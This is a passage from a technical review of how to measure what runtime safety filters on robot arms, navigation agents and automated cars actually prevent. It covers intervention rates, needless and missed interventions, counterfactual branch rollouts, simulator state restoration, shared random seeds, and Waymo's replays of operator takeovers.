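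The solver status matters because a failed filter can look like an inactive one. If the solver finds no answer and the software sends the proposal unchanged, then *u* = *a*, and a simple comparison finds no intervention at the most dangerous step of the episode. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2026) addresses this for filters with one safety constraint and a limit on each motor command. Its method distinguishes three outcomes: a command verified as safe, proof that no safe command exists, and a numerical case it could not resolve. The method finishes in a bounded number of steps, at most 14 for an arm with seven commands.

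A filter can also fail by computing its correction too slowly. Tabbara and colleagues' filter takes about 220 ms per step, but a 20 Hz controller allows only 50 ms. Their simulator waits for the filter to finish, so the delay does not affect their results. A real arm would keep moving, and the correction might no longer suit its position when it arrived.

### Why intervention rates are not comparable across filters

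The gripper example shows how much the rate depends on the filter's settings. When only α changes and the same policy stops itself at 0.05 m, the filter intervenes on 22 steps with α = 1 per second, 10 with α = 2, 4 with α = 3, and none with α = 6. All four filters are equally valid, because each keeps any policy from reaching the obstacle if the arm follows speed commands exactly.

Cao and colleagues' results with Simplex show the same thing. They varied the backup's takeover margin from 0 (the edge of the safe region) to 1 (the backup is always in control), and the system had no violations on the cart-pole task at any setting. An evaluator could therefore get an intervention rate of 100%, or a much lower one, with no violations in either case.

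Kim and colleagues compare filters by their filter-inactive sets, the states in which a filter leaves the policy's action unchanged. They prove that gatekeeper's set includes every state in MPS's set, and possibly more. This is because MPS tests only an almost immediate switch to the backup, while gatekeeper also accepts states where the backup becomes available later.

They tested MPS and gatekeeper in simulation, along with Backup CBF, which uses a simulated backup manoeuvre to define the constraints of a quadratic program. In the first test, a robot had to travel down a corridor that a faster obstacle repeatedly swept from wall to wall. The only refuge was a pocket at the side. Backup CBF intervened on 71.2% of steps, MPS on 44.7% and gatekeeper on 12.5%. With Backup CBF and MPS, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. Gatekeeper sent it to the pocket once,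 then let it continue. The intervention rates reflect both the size of each filter's inactive set and the states that each robot visited, because a robot that keeps retreating faces the obstacle more often.

The second test, on a simulated motorway, shows needless interventions more clearly. The car's lane was clear, another vehicle occupied the next lane, and the backup manoeuvre was a change to an empty lane further over. Gatekeeper never intervened in five trials, so those trials show that the unfiltered controller was safe. Backup CBF intervened on 39.2% of steps and MPS on 32.5%, and both made unnecessary lane changes. Their safety test depended on whether the backup manoeuvre was available, not on where the controller was steering the car.

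Rates are no better as a measure of protection. Tabbara and colleagues' filter takes its constraint as text, such as "avoid the wine bottle". A learned critic estimates how close the robot would come to a violation if it took the proposed action and then acted as safely as possible. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples alternatives and sends the closest one that passes. The researchers compared this general filter with a set of specialised ones, each trained for a single constraint, on the same 50 scenes per task. The proposals came from scripted controllers that ignored the obstacles. These are the results when the filters received exact object positions from the simulator:

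| Task | Filter | Intervention rate | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | None | – | 76% |
| Moving a block | Specialised | 17.7% | 48% |
| Moving a block | General | 8.8% | 46% |
| Wiping a table | None | – | 84% |
| Wiping a table | Specialised | 20.4% | 18% |
| Wiping a table | General | 19.4% | 48% |

When moving a block, the general filter intervened half as often as the other filter and gave almost the same protection (46% versus 48%, a difference of one episode in 50). When wiping, the two filters intervened about equally often, but one allowed 9 collisions and the other 24. An evaluator who had only the intervention rates would have misjudged both comparisons.

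A filter can also intervene often for reasons unrelated to danger. In a third task, the constraint specified which coloured block to grasp next, and the researchers arranged each scene so that the scripted controller started towards the wrong one. In the version with four blocks to stack and camera images as input, the general filter intervened on 69% of steps. Most of these interventions steered the arm to the correct block, which is part of the task.

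The replacement action also affects the intervention rate, because it determines where the robot goes next. Tabbara and colleagues kept the critic fixed but sent the output of a learned safety policy instead of the closest passing action. When the robot stacked three blocks from images, the intervention rate rose from 32% to 49% and success fell from 52% to 33%. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) also compares responses while keeping the detection rule and margin fixed. Retreating preserved substantially more task success than holding still. Minimal corrections left considerably more hazard than retreating, because they can keep the carried object near the boundary, where the filter may have to intervene again.

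The battery study also found that the robot's exposure to the hazard depended on whether its normal path crossed the two terminals, and at what height. A low rate may therefore mean only that the task never took the robot near the hazard.

### Correct, needless and missed interventions

An intervention is correct if the proposed action would have led to a violation and needless if it would not. A missed intervention is a dangerous proposal that the filter accepts, which leaves any later protective layer to handle the risk. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), which applies a filter to a language model's output, treats needless interventions as the false alarms of a statistical test. For its filter, a less strict threshold produces fewer false alarms but typically smaller safety gains.

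Tabbara and colleagues checked for needless blocking by placing two objects in each scene and naming only one as an obstacle. They ran the filter twice, once with the controller heading for the named object and once with it heading for the other, which it was permitted to touch. In the block-moving scenes, the robot touched the named object in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%. In the wiping scenes, the figures were 38% and 56%. The filter clearly distinguished the two objects. Needless blocking probably occurred in some of the runs where the robot never reached the permitted object, but without an unfiltered comparison, it is unclear how many.

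Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure needless refusals directly. A latent safety filter works from a latent, a compressed numerical summary of camera images and other sensor readings. If the compression discards the position of an obstacle, the filter must treat safe and dangerous situations alike. The authors group similar latents and actions into cells. To refuse every dangerous action, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse every safe action that shares a cell with a dangerous one. They call the share of safe actions that fall in such cells the overlap, and prove that it is the smallest share such a filter can refuse if it accepts no dangerous actions.

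Mootz and colleagues tested filters in a simulation where a planner pushed a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. When the filter rejected an action, the ball braked. One filter used the planner's own latent, which they had trained without safety labels. Another used a separate latent trained only on safety labels. The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's latent and 44–46% for the safety latent. The final filters could make finer distinctions within a cell, so they rejected fewer safe actions than you would expect from the overlap. With each threshold set to accept about 2% of dangerous actions, the filter on the planner's latent rejected 30.2% of safe actions and the one on the safety latent rejected 16.1%.

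In the logged data, which came from random actions, 16.8% of actions were dangerous. Applying the measured rates to 1,000 such actions gives roughly these counts:

| Outcome | Proposed action | Filter's decision | Planner's latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct intervention | Dangerous | Refuses | 165 | 164 |
| Needless intervention | Safe | Refuses | 251 | 134 |
| Missed intervention | Dangerous | Accepts | 3 | 4 |
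| No intervention needed | Safe | Accepts | 581 | 698 |

The filters catch almost the same number of dangerous actions, but their intervention rates are 42% and 30%. Needless interventions make up about 60% of the first filter's log and 45% of the second's. Some training methods penalise a policy for each intervention, and with either filter a large share of those penalties would be for safe actions.

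Mootz and colleagues also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it made 484 needless interventions and missed 116 necessary ones. The filter on the safety latent was correct on both scenes in 86% of pairs.

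The needless refusals made the planner reach its goal less often. When the goal was reachable, the planner reached it in 72% of episodes without a filter, 39% with the filter on its own latent, and 72% with a filter on the safety latent. The filter on the safety latent was less conservative and allowed more collisions with walls, in 6% of episodes instead of 1%, compared with 37% without any filter.

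Even the interventions in the "correct" row may have been unnecessary for a particular policy. Mootz and colleagues label an action dangerous if the ball touches something during the action or while it brakes afterwards. A policy that would have steered around the block instead of braking might have avoided the contact. The label therefore shows whether the backup could have recovered from the action, as in Kim and colleagues' motorway test, but not what the policy would have done next.

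## How can a prevented violation be counted in simulation?

In a simulator, an evaluator can rerun an episode with the safety filter off and see what the policy does alone. The result depends on where the rerun starts and how long it lasts. For one episode where a filter holds a gripper near a vase, three reasonable ways of counting prevented collisions give 0, 50 and 1.

### Three counts and what they measure

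In what follows, *sₜ*, *aₜ* and *uₜ* are the values of *s*, *a* and *u* at step *t* of a run with the filter on. The shortest rerun tries the proposed action for one step:

one-step count = Σ*ₜ* max(0, *c*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) − *c*(*sₜ*, *uₜ*)),

where the cost *c* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A step adds 1 if the proposal would have broken a constraint immediately and the executed action did not. This works for hazards that develop within one step, such as an excessive joint torque, but misses slower ones.

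A branch rollout from the recorded state *sₜ* runs for *H* steps with the filter off. Let *V*(*sₜ*, *H*, off) be 1 if a violation occurs in that time and 0 if not, and let *V*(*sₜ*, *H*, on) be the same for the run with the filter on. Summing over the steps with an intervention gives

branch count = Σ*ₜ* max(0, *V*(*sₜ*, *H*, off) − *V*(*sₜ*, *H*, on)).

This count measures how often the policy was heading for a violation that the filter prevented. The policy receives new observations during the branch and can correct itself, so if it approaches an obstacle but stops in time, nothing is added to the count.

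The longest rerun covers the whole episode. If *M*(off) and *M*(on) are the numbers of violations in two complete episodes from the same starting state, then

episode count = *M*(off) − *M*(on).

*M*(off) measures violations by the policy alone, and *M*(on) measures violations by the policy and filter together. The difference, *M*(off) − *M*(on), is negative if the filter causes more violations than it prevents.

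Clipping and the low-level controller stay on in all three reruns, including when the proposed action replaces the filtered one. Otherwise, violations that clipping or the controller would have prevented would be counted as prevented by the filter.

Mootz and colleagues labeled actions using rollouts in which the backup takes over after one action. These rollouts show instead whether the filter could have waited one more step.

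### Why the counts disagree

Suppose the policy proposes moving 1 cm forward at every step, and the filter holds the gripper 3 cm from a vase for 50 steps, until the episode times out. Each branch runs for its full length, even past the time limit.

| Method | Prevented collisions |
|---|---|
| One-step test | 0 |
| Branch rollouts, *H* = 2 | 0 |
| Branch rollouts, *H* = 5 | 50 |
| Whole episode with the filter off | 1 |

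One step would leave the gripper 2 cm short of the vase, so the one-step test detects no collision. The gripper would hit the vase on the third step, so every five-step branch results in a collision. In the unfiltered episode, the gripper knocks the vase over once. The 50 predicted collisions therefore count the same danger 50 times.

The counts also differ because an intervention changes where the robot goes next. If the two runs share their random numbers, they are identical until the first intervention, so a branch from that point reproduces the next *H* steps of the unfiltered episode. Later branches start from states the filter helped to create. For example, the filter might steer the gripper around the vase and towards a jug, then intervene again. The branch from each intervention would contain a collision, for a total of two. Without the filter, the gripper might push the vase aside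 and reach its goal without going near the jug, so the episode count would be 1. The jug collision shouldn't be counted as a violation by the unfiltered policy, but it matters to someone who wants to know how the policy behaves after this filter has redirected it.

Ending episodes at the first collision can also make the count too low. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on training driving policies, describes this practice as common in reinforcement learning and notes that the policy's estimated return then covers only the time up to that collision. *M*(off) can't exceed 1 under this rule, so if the policy alone would have knocked over four glasses and the filter saved all of them, the episode's count is 1 instead of 4.

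The count can be zero even when the filter has prevented a collision. Suppose the unfiltered robot hits a glass at step 40, which ends the episode. The filtered robot gets past the glass and hits a cup at step 200. Each run contains one collision, so the difference between the totals is zero. Letting episodes continue after a collision fixes this if the task can still go on. Otherwise, the evaluator should compare the share of episodes with a violation and the time to the first violation instead of the totals.

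The horizon *H* needs similar care, because short branches miss slow dangers and long ones may include a later hazard unrelated to the intervention. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, when they studied collisions that did happen in simulated traffic. They rewound the simulation to shortly before each collision and reran it with a changed driving policy to see whether the car could have avoided the collision. They went back only as far as the minimum reaction time, because an earlier restart could change the car's whole trajectory. They also reran the other vehicles' policies instead of replaying their recorded motion, so those vehicles could react to the change.

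A filter that intervenes long before contact needs longer branches. Reporting results at several horizons shows how much the choice of horizon affects the results. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark that restarts VLAs from the middle of failed episodes, uses a main horizon of 1,200 steps and repeats the analysis with 600 and 1,800.

### Grouping hits into events

Even within one run, the number of collisions depends on how the evaluator groups them. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested agents that follow written directions through simulated homes. They defined a collision step as a forward move that the simulator shortened because of an obstacle, and a collision event as an unbroken sequence of such steps. An older agent, CMA, averaged 299.8 collision steps per episode but only 3.63 events, because it kept pressing against the same obstacle.

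Pham and colleagues then added a guard that blocks risky forward moves, turns the agent and hands control back. With the guard, CMA's collision steps fell by 98%, to 6.3 per episode, but its events rose to 5.78 because the guard had split long presses into short contacts. Across the five agents they tested, 51% to 71% of the remaining events occurred within 12 actions of another event. Merging those events left 0.95 to 2.81 per episode, below each agent's count without the guard. A fair comparison needs to apply the same merging to the runs with and without the guard, since merging events in only one would lower its count whether or not the guard helped.

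Collision counts also depend on how the simulator handles contact. For the figures above, obstacles stopped the agent. When the simulator let the agent slide along obstacles instead, CMA without the guard had 27.2 collision steps and 1.54 events per episode. The filtered and unfiltered runs must therefore use the same collision setting.

These rules prevent most double counting:

- Treat consecutive violating steps as one event if they involve the same constraint and the same object.
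- Merge events with the same object that are no more than *G* steps apart, and report *G*.
- Group interventions in the same way, and count a predicted violation only once per group.
- If the robot returns to the same object later, count a new event only if it first moved away by a stated distance.
- Apply the same rules to filtered runs, unfiltered runs and branches.

Under these rules, the 50 predicted collisions with the vase count as one. The simplest approach is to start a branch only at the first step of each group, but if the filter intervenes early, that branch may end before the collision. Starting branches at several steps and then merging their results is less likely to miss the collision, but it is slower.

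An evaluator can avoid grouping by scoring each episode as safe or unsafe, as Fan and colleagues do. But then an episode in which the filter prevents four of five collisions counts the same as one in which it prevents none.

### Restoring the exact state

A branch is useful only if it starts from exactly the recorded state, and restoring positions and velocities isn't enough to ensure that. *Simulation*, in the documentation for LIBERO's physics engine, MuJoCo, defines an "integration state" that contains every input to the next step. It adds the internal state of the actuators, stored past signals, the clock, plugin data, control signals, applied forces, and the accelerations from the previous step, which the engine uses as a first guess when it solves for contact forces.

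A program that copies all of this gets identical results from the original and the copy. Leaving out the first guess makes a negligible difference to one step, but such differences often grow exponentially until the two paths diverge. In a cluttered scene, that could turn a near miss into a collision, and a collision caused by the incomplete copy would be counted as one the filter prevented.

The software around the physics engine also has a state. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a training method that restarts simulations from earlier points, also saves cached observations. For Atari games, it also saves the recent frames the policy receives and the random-number generator's state. A branched robot simulation may need the policy's memory, the controller's current target and any settings that the filter updates during the run.

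To count prevented violations, the simulation branch should execute the actions still in the policy's queue, because they are part of what the policy proposed. If the filter intervenes on the third action of five, the branch should execute that action and the remaining two before it queries the policy again. *FailPoint-X* empties the queue after each restart, which makes sense because it compares different policies and each should make its own plan. *RESCUE* (2026), a method for testing whether a VLA monitor's alarms are worth acting on, avoids leftover actions by saving states only at the boundaries between chunks.

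Some physics engines can't restore every state. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* warns that resuming its PhysX engine from a saved state in which objects are touching can give different results each time. The saved scene omits internal contact data that PhysX keeps across steps. This is a serious problem for manipulation, where the gripper is often holding something and most objects rest on a surface. NVIDIA recommends restarting from the beginning. An evaluator can replay the recorded actions from the first step up to the intervention, then switch the filter off. Every branch then takes longer because it repeats the earlier part of the episode.

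A simple check can catch bad copies in any engine. *RESCUE* turns off random disturbances, restores a saved state and confirms that the run continues exactly as it did the first time. *FailPoint-X* counts restoration errors as failed attempts at the task. When counting violations, it is better to report these errors separately, since a failed restoration is not evidence about the policy's safety.

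### Sharing random numbers

Many VLAs sample their actions at random, so two branches from the same state can end differently. The evaluator can run several branches and replace the 0 or 1 in the branch count with the share that end in a violation. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) estimates the chance of task success this way, with four branches per state. Its policy, OpenVLA, takes only the current camera image and the instruction as input, so restoring the simulator restores everything that determines the next action except the policy's random numbers.

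Four branches give only a rough estimate. Even if none contains a collision, the true probability of a collision could be as high as 53%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

Paired rollouts reduce some of this noise by giving the filtered and unfiltered runs the same task, starting state and random numbers. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the formula for *n* pairs:

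variance with pairing = variance without pairing − (2/*n*) × covariance of the two outcomes.

Pairing improves the estimate when the outcomes with and without the filter tend to rise and fall together, for instance because a crowded table is dangerous in both cases. It has no effect if the outcomes are unrelated, and it makes the estimate worse if one tends to rise when the other falls.

Giving both runs the same seed is not always enough. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) explains why for disease models. A seed determines one long sequence of random numbers. When one run uses a number that the other doesn't, every later number can be used for a different purpose in each run. A filter that samples alternative actions causes this problem if it shares a generator with the policy. After the first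 intervention, the policy would receive different noise in the two runs, even at steps where the filter does nothing.

Klein and colleagues solve this by giving each kind of random decision its own sequence of random numbers and resetting that sequence to a known position at every time step. For a robot, the software could derive each random number from the episode's seed, the component that uses it and the step number. The policy would then receive the same noise at step 80 in both runs, no matter how many random numbers the filter had used.

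Matching the random numbers still doesn't give a unique answer about a single episode. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that different ways of turning random numbers into outcomes can produce the same average results but different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose 30% of episodes are unsafe without a filter and 6% are unsafe with it. These averages fit whether the 6% would all have been unsafe anyway or were all made unsafe by the filter. The number of episodes the filter made safe or unsafe depends partly on how the simulator assigns its random numbers. Repeating each starting state with several seeds shows how stable these counts are.

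### A procedure for paired and branch rollouts

The following procedure produces all the counts except the one-step test, which needs only one extra simulated step at each intervention.

1. Before any run, fix the constraints, the horizon *H*, the merging gap *G* and the number of branches per state.
2. Choose a task, a starting state and a seed. Run the policy with the filter's check switched on but its output ignored. Record every violation and every alarm.
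3. Restore the starting state and repeat the run with the same seed and the filter in control. Confirm that the two runs match up to the first intervention.
4. At the start of each group of interventions, save the complete state of the simulator, policy, controller and random-number generators.
5. Restore each saved state with the filter on. Set aside any state from which the run does not repeat exactly.
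6. From each remaining state, run the branches for *H* steps with the filter off and every other layer on.
7. Group the violations in all runs into events by the same rules.
8. Count a prevented violation when an event occurs in the branch but not in the filtered run over the same *H* steps. With several branches, use the share in which this happens.
9. Compare the two complete episodes, and report how many episodes changed from unsafe to safe and how many changed from safe to unsafe.

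Step 2 runs the check without letting it act because the check itself might affect the run, for example by using up random numbers or failing to restore the simulator properly. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) measured this effect for a filter that simulates each proposal before the robot executes it. Across 200 pairs of episodes, running the check without acting on it changed the safety result in one pair and task success in none. Where the recorded paths differed, the first difference was in a camera image. The results within a pair can therefore occasionally differ for reasons unrelated to the filter's interventions.

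The same run also shows how often a violation followed an alarm when nobody intervened, which helps to identify needless interventions.

### Fifty episodes made safe and three made unsafe

Bolla used the simulator as the filter's predictor, so the filter's prediction for each proposal was exact. The main policy, π0.5, produced chunks of 10 actions covering half a second, and the robot executed five of them before querying the policy again. At each query, π0.5 generated 16 candidate chunks from different random seeds. The first was the chunk the robot would have used without the filter.

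The filter saved the simulator's state, ran the first chunk for all 10 steps and restored the state. If the chunk broke no constraint, the robot executed it. Otherwise, the filter simulated the other 15 chunks and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations. When all 16 were unsafe, it also tried two short fallback motions and used one if that reduced the number of violations. One fallback lifted the gripper by about 2 cm, and the other lifted it while moving it about 1.2 cm away from the nearest object that wasn't part of the task.

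An episode counted as unsafe if it broke any of four SafeVLA-Bench constraints: the 5 mm limit on how far the robot could move objects outside the task, the 200 N force limit, the ban on self-collision, and the tilt limit. Bolla kept the original thresholds except on LIBERO-10, where the tilt limit was 30° instead of 15°. The filter still used 15° in its predictions there, so it was stricter than the scoring.

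On LIBERO-10, the share of safe episodes rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, although the filter replaced the first chunk at only 4.9% of decisions. The 200 pairs divide as follows:

| | Safe with filter | Unsafe with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe without filter | 138 | 3 |
| Unsafe without filter | 50 | 9 |

Unsafe episodes fell from 59 without the filter to 12 with it, a net change of 47 episodes, or 23.5 percentage points. The net change doesn't show how many episodes the filter fixed or broke, because it would be the same if the filter had fixed 47 and broken none, or fixed 59 and broken 12. In the 50 episodes it fixed, the filter kept the policy's behaviour from producing an unsafe result. The 3 it broke were safe without the filter, so those violations can't be attributed to the policy alone. Running the check alone changed one pair in 200, so one of the 3 might be noise, but noise at that rate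 can't explain the 50.

The pairing made the estimate only a little more precise. By Sharma's formula, these 200 pairs are about as informative as 250 pairs of independent runs. The main benefit of pairing was that it showed which episodes changed.

Results for the other policies and task sets also support reporting both numbers. LIBERO-Plus is LIBERO with altered scenes, and RoboCasa is a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

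| Policy and tasks | Pairs | Made safe | Made unsafe | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Spatial | 400 | 46 | 0 | +11.5 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 200 | 50 | 3 | +23.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 64 | 1 | +12.6 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 500 | 122 | 7 | +23.0 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 74 | 0 | +14.8 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus-Spatial | 210 | 33 | 0 | +15.7 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus-10 | 210 | 55 | 1 | +25.7 |
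| π0.5, three RoboCasa tasks | 107 | 33 | 0 | +30.8 |

On LIBERO-10, the net changes for π0.5 and π0-FAST were almost the same, but without the filter, 29.5% of π0.5's episodes were unsafe, compared with 59.6% of π0-FAST's. A filter's net benefit is therefore a poor measure of how safe the underlying policy is.

The RoboCasa row covers 107 of the 150 pairs that Bolla ran. Bolla left out the other 43 because the two runs in each pair already differed at the first decision.

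Filters can break many more episodes than this. Pham and colleagues' guard turned 173 failures into successes for a navigation agent called ETP-R1, but it also turned 46 successes into failures. These counts measure task success, not safety, but the net gain of 6.9 points hides them in the same way. Across the five agents, 49–62% of the remaining collision steps occurred during the guard's own escape moves, when the agent met a boundary that its depth cameras hadn't shown.

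### Detecting an unsafe proposal and choosing a safe one

A filter must detect that a proposed action is dangerous and then choose a safe substitute. Counting the violations a policy was heading for requires only detection, and Bolla's experiments suggest that detection needs much less accurate information than choosing a substitute does.

Bolla added small random errors to the positions of objects in the filter's copy of the scene. On LIBERO-Spatial, with a median error of 2.35 mm, the filter still detected unsafe proposals with an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe proposal gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the filter chose a safe substitute in only 61% of decisions, down from 100%. A random choice would have been safe 28% of the time. For the constraint on moving other objects, an error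 of 1.57 mm removed half of the filter's advantage over chance. That estimate is based on only 18 decisions, and its confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 3.13 mm.

Choosing between candidates is probably harder because they come from the same state and may differ by only a few millimetres. A small error can then change which of them avoids an object, even when the gripper is clearly heading for a collision.

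Detection can still fail when position error affects the constraint itself. When the filter controlled the robot with a median position error of 3.18 mm, it lost 70% of its safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. Part of the loss occurred because some objects already appeared to have moved more than 5 mm, so the filter couldn't detect a new violation. When Bolla shifted each object's reference position by the same error, the losses fell to 39% and 21%.

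Position estimates can also have a small median error but occasional large ones. A neural network that estimated positions from camera images had a median error of 0.56 mm for objects outside the task. For objects in the task, the median was 2.85 mm, and one in ten errors exceeded 19.5 mm. At a quarter of decisions, these estimates made it look as if the robot had already broken a constraint. An evaluator who relies on estimated positions should therefore check the largest errors as well as the median.

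Bolla trained several neural networks to predict whether a proposed chunk would cause a violation. The best reached an AUROC of 0.864, but a network given only the state did equally well. When ranking 16 proposals from the same state, the networks that received the proposals scored 0.551 to 0.560, barely better than chance. They had mostly learned to recognise dangerous situations. A violation count based on such a network could penalise a careful policy for working near a glass, even if the policy always moved around the glass. Simulating each policy's actual proposals avoids this problem.

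### Fallbacks, friction and failed restorations

The number of prevented violations also depends on how the filter responds to unsafe actions. Of the 50 LIBERO-10 episodes that became safe, 21 used at least one fallback motion. In 44% of the decisions where the first chunk was unsafe, none of 64 samples from π0.5 was safe. When Bolla removed the fallbacks, the safety rate was 9.5 points lower than with the full filter. When Bolla kept the fallbacks but removed the choice among the policy's other candidates, the rate was 3.5 points lower, and the confidence interval included zero.

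These versions used the same policy and the same test for danger but prevented different numbers of violations. An evaluator comparing policies should therefore keep the filter fixed and also report the violations that occur without it.

Preventing violations lowered task success on LIBERO-10 from 88.0% to 83.0%, but the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%.

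Errors in the simulator carry over into all of these counts. In another test on LIBERO-10, Bolla changed the friction in the filter's copy by 10%. The share of safe choices was 69% when friction was too low and 64% when it was too high, compared with 82% for a position error of 9.42 mm and 44% for random choice. The test covered only choosing, so the effect of a friction error on detection is unclear. But friction helps determine how far a pushed object slides, so a small change in friction could move the object past a 5 mm limit. Rerunning the unfiltered episodes with a range of plausible friction values would show how much the count depends on friction.

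Bolla's filter also needs a simulator that can restore its state exactly, and exact restoration failed on ManiSkill3 and SimplerEnv, two robot benchmarks that use PhysX. Paired whole episodes may still work there, because both runs can start from the beginning and don't need a state saved mid-contact.

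## How can prevented violations be counted on real machines?

When a safety filter stops a real robot arm short of a glass, an evaluator can't restore the exact state of the arm and its surroundings and let the proposed action run. Even if they could, the action might break the glass or injure someone. The evaluator therefore sees only the run with the filter on and has to estimate what would have happened without it.

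The most detailed published precedent comes from driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) estimated what Waymo's automated cars would have hit if their human operators had never taken over.

### Waymo's replay of operator takeovers

In 2019, Waymo's software drove cars 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained operator behind the wheel who could take over at any time. The operator acted as a safety filter. When the operator took over, the software's driving was the proposed action, and the operator's steering and braking were the executed action. Schwall and colleagues also included 65,000 miles that the cars drove with nobody behind the wheel, up to September 2020.

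For each takeover, Waymo estimated the missing outcome in up to four steps.

1. **Restart the software.** A simulator loaded the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from before the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data. It then ran the software version that had been driving the car.
2. **Check for overlap.** Waymo compared the simulated path with the recorded positions of other road users. An overlap meant a possible collision.
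3. **Replace recorded motion where necessary.** Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the operator took over and kept going. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so the recorded car would run into the simulated one. In such cases, Waymo replaced the recorded motion with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.
4. **Grade the contact.** If the contact remained, Waymo estimated the likelihood of injury from the object, the impact speed and the angle.

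Each replay is a branch rollout that starts from a road log and lasts a few seconds.

The cars had 20 actual contacts, including very minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. The replays added 27 contacts that takeovers had prevented. They also indicated that two of the actual contacts would have been more severe without the takeover, so Schwall and colleagues counted those two by their simulated outcomes. This gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts:

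| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing vehicle | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** |
| Severe enough to trigger an airbag | 3 | 5 |

Counting only actual contacts would have missed more than half of the 47 events and given the wrong idea of which situations were difficult for the software. Of the 18 actual contacts, 14 were rear-end collisions, all with another driver running into the back of the Waymo car. Only one of the 18 was an angled collision, compared with 15 of all 47 events. In four of those 15, the Waymo car slowed for a right turn with its signal on, another car tried to pass on the right, and the simulated software turned across its path. The operator took over each time, so the actual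 contacts include no collision of this kind. In the four actual collisions at right turns, another driver hit the Waymo car from behind.

Counting every takeover as a prevented collision would have misled in the other direction, overstating the danger about a thousandfold. Most takeovers had nothing to do with safety, and more than 99.9% led to no simulated contact. Since 29 did, there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles or so.

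### What the simulated contacts depend on

Waymo's choice of the 2019 software suits attribution. Engineers had used the 2019 takeovers to improve later versions, so a newer version might have avoided collisions that the 2019 software was heading for. But the results describe only the 2019 software.

The human response model is a weaker point because it produces one reaction to each situation, although real drivers vary. Suppose 1,000 takeovers each carried a 1% chance of a collision because the other driver might have been looking away. A model of an attentive driver brakes in time in every case, so the count is 0 when the expected number is 10. Conversely, a takeover with a 60% chance of a collision may count as a full contact. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge errors in both directions and suggest assigning probabilities to the outcomes instead. Missed contacts are the greater worry because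 the no-contact group is so much larger. If the replays missed a contact in one of every 1,000 takeovers, the simulated total would double.

Some responses were also a matter of judgement. In the head-on case, a car approached in the wrong lane late at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. This result assumes that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react.

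Longer replays are less accurate because errors in predicted behaviour accumulate. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems and fitted a braking model to what drivers did next. When they also had to predict the motion of the car ahead, the typical error in the gap between the cars was 0.39 m over one second and 1.84 m over five. Short replays avoid much of this error but miss collisions that take longer to develop. Waymo's replays also stopped at the first impact, so they left out any secondary collision.

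The same data show two problems with the restart point. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system registered the switch to manual control, usually by a fraction of a second. A replay that starts at the logged switch may therefore include some of the driver's own braking. Recorded signals can also omit the hazard, so a replay built from them alone could show a clear road. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 safety-critical cases in which a car was closing rapidly on the one ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or didn't match them.

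Finally, Waymo ran the cars, built the simulator and graded the results itself, and its response models are proprietary. Schwall and colleagues described each type of contact and drew diagrams of the most severe ones, so outsiders can judge whether those contacts are plausible. But they can't check the far larger group of takeovers that Waymo classified as harmless.

### Takeover reporting since 2020

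Waymo still uses counterfactual replay. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company applies before it releases new software. For one of them, Waymo predicts a collision rate from observed and simulated collisions and compares it with a human benchmark. The paper does not publish the targets, and Waymo's own committees review the evidence and approve releases.

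Driving without an operator removes part of the problem, because no takeover can prevent a collision that the software would have caused. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026) quotes a Waymo figure of nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. Those miles can be used to check earlier predictions, which Favarò and colleagues describe as a necessary part of the process. But a new software version has no such record when the company decides whether to release it. The record also still reflects the software together with any protective layers inside the car.

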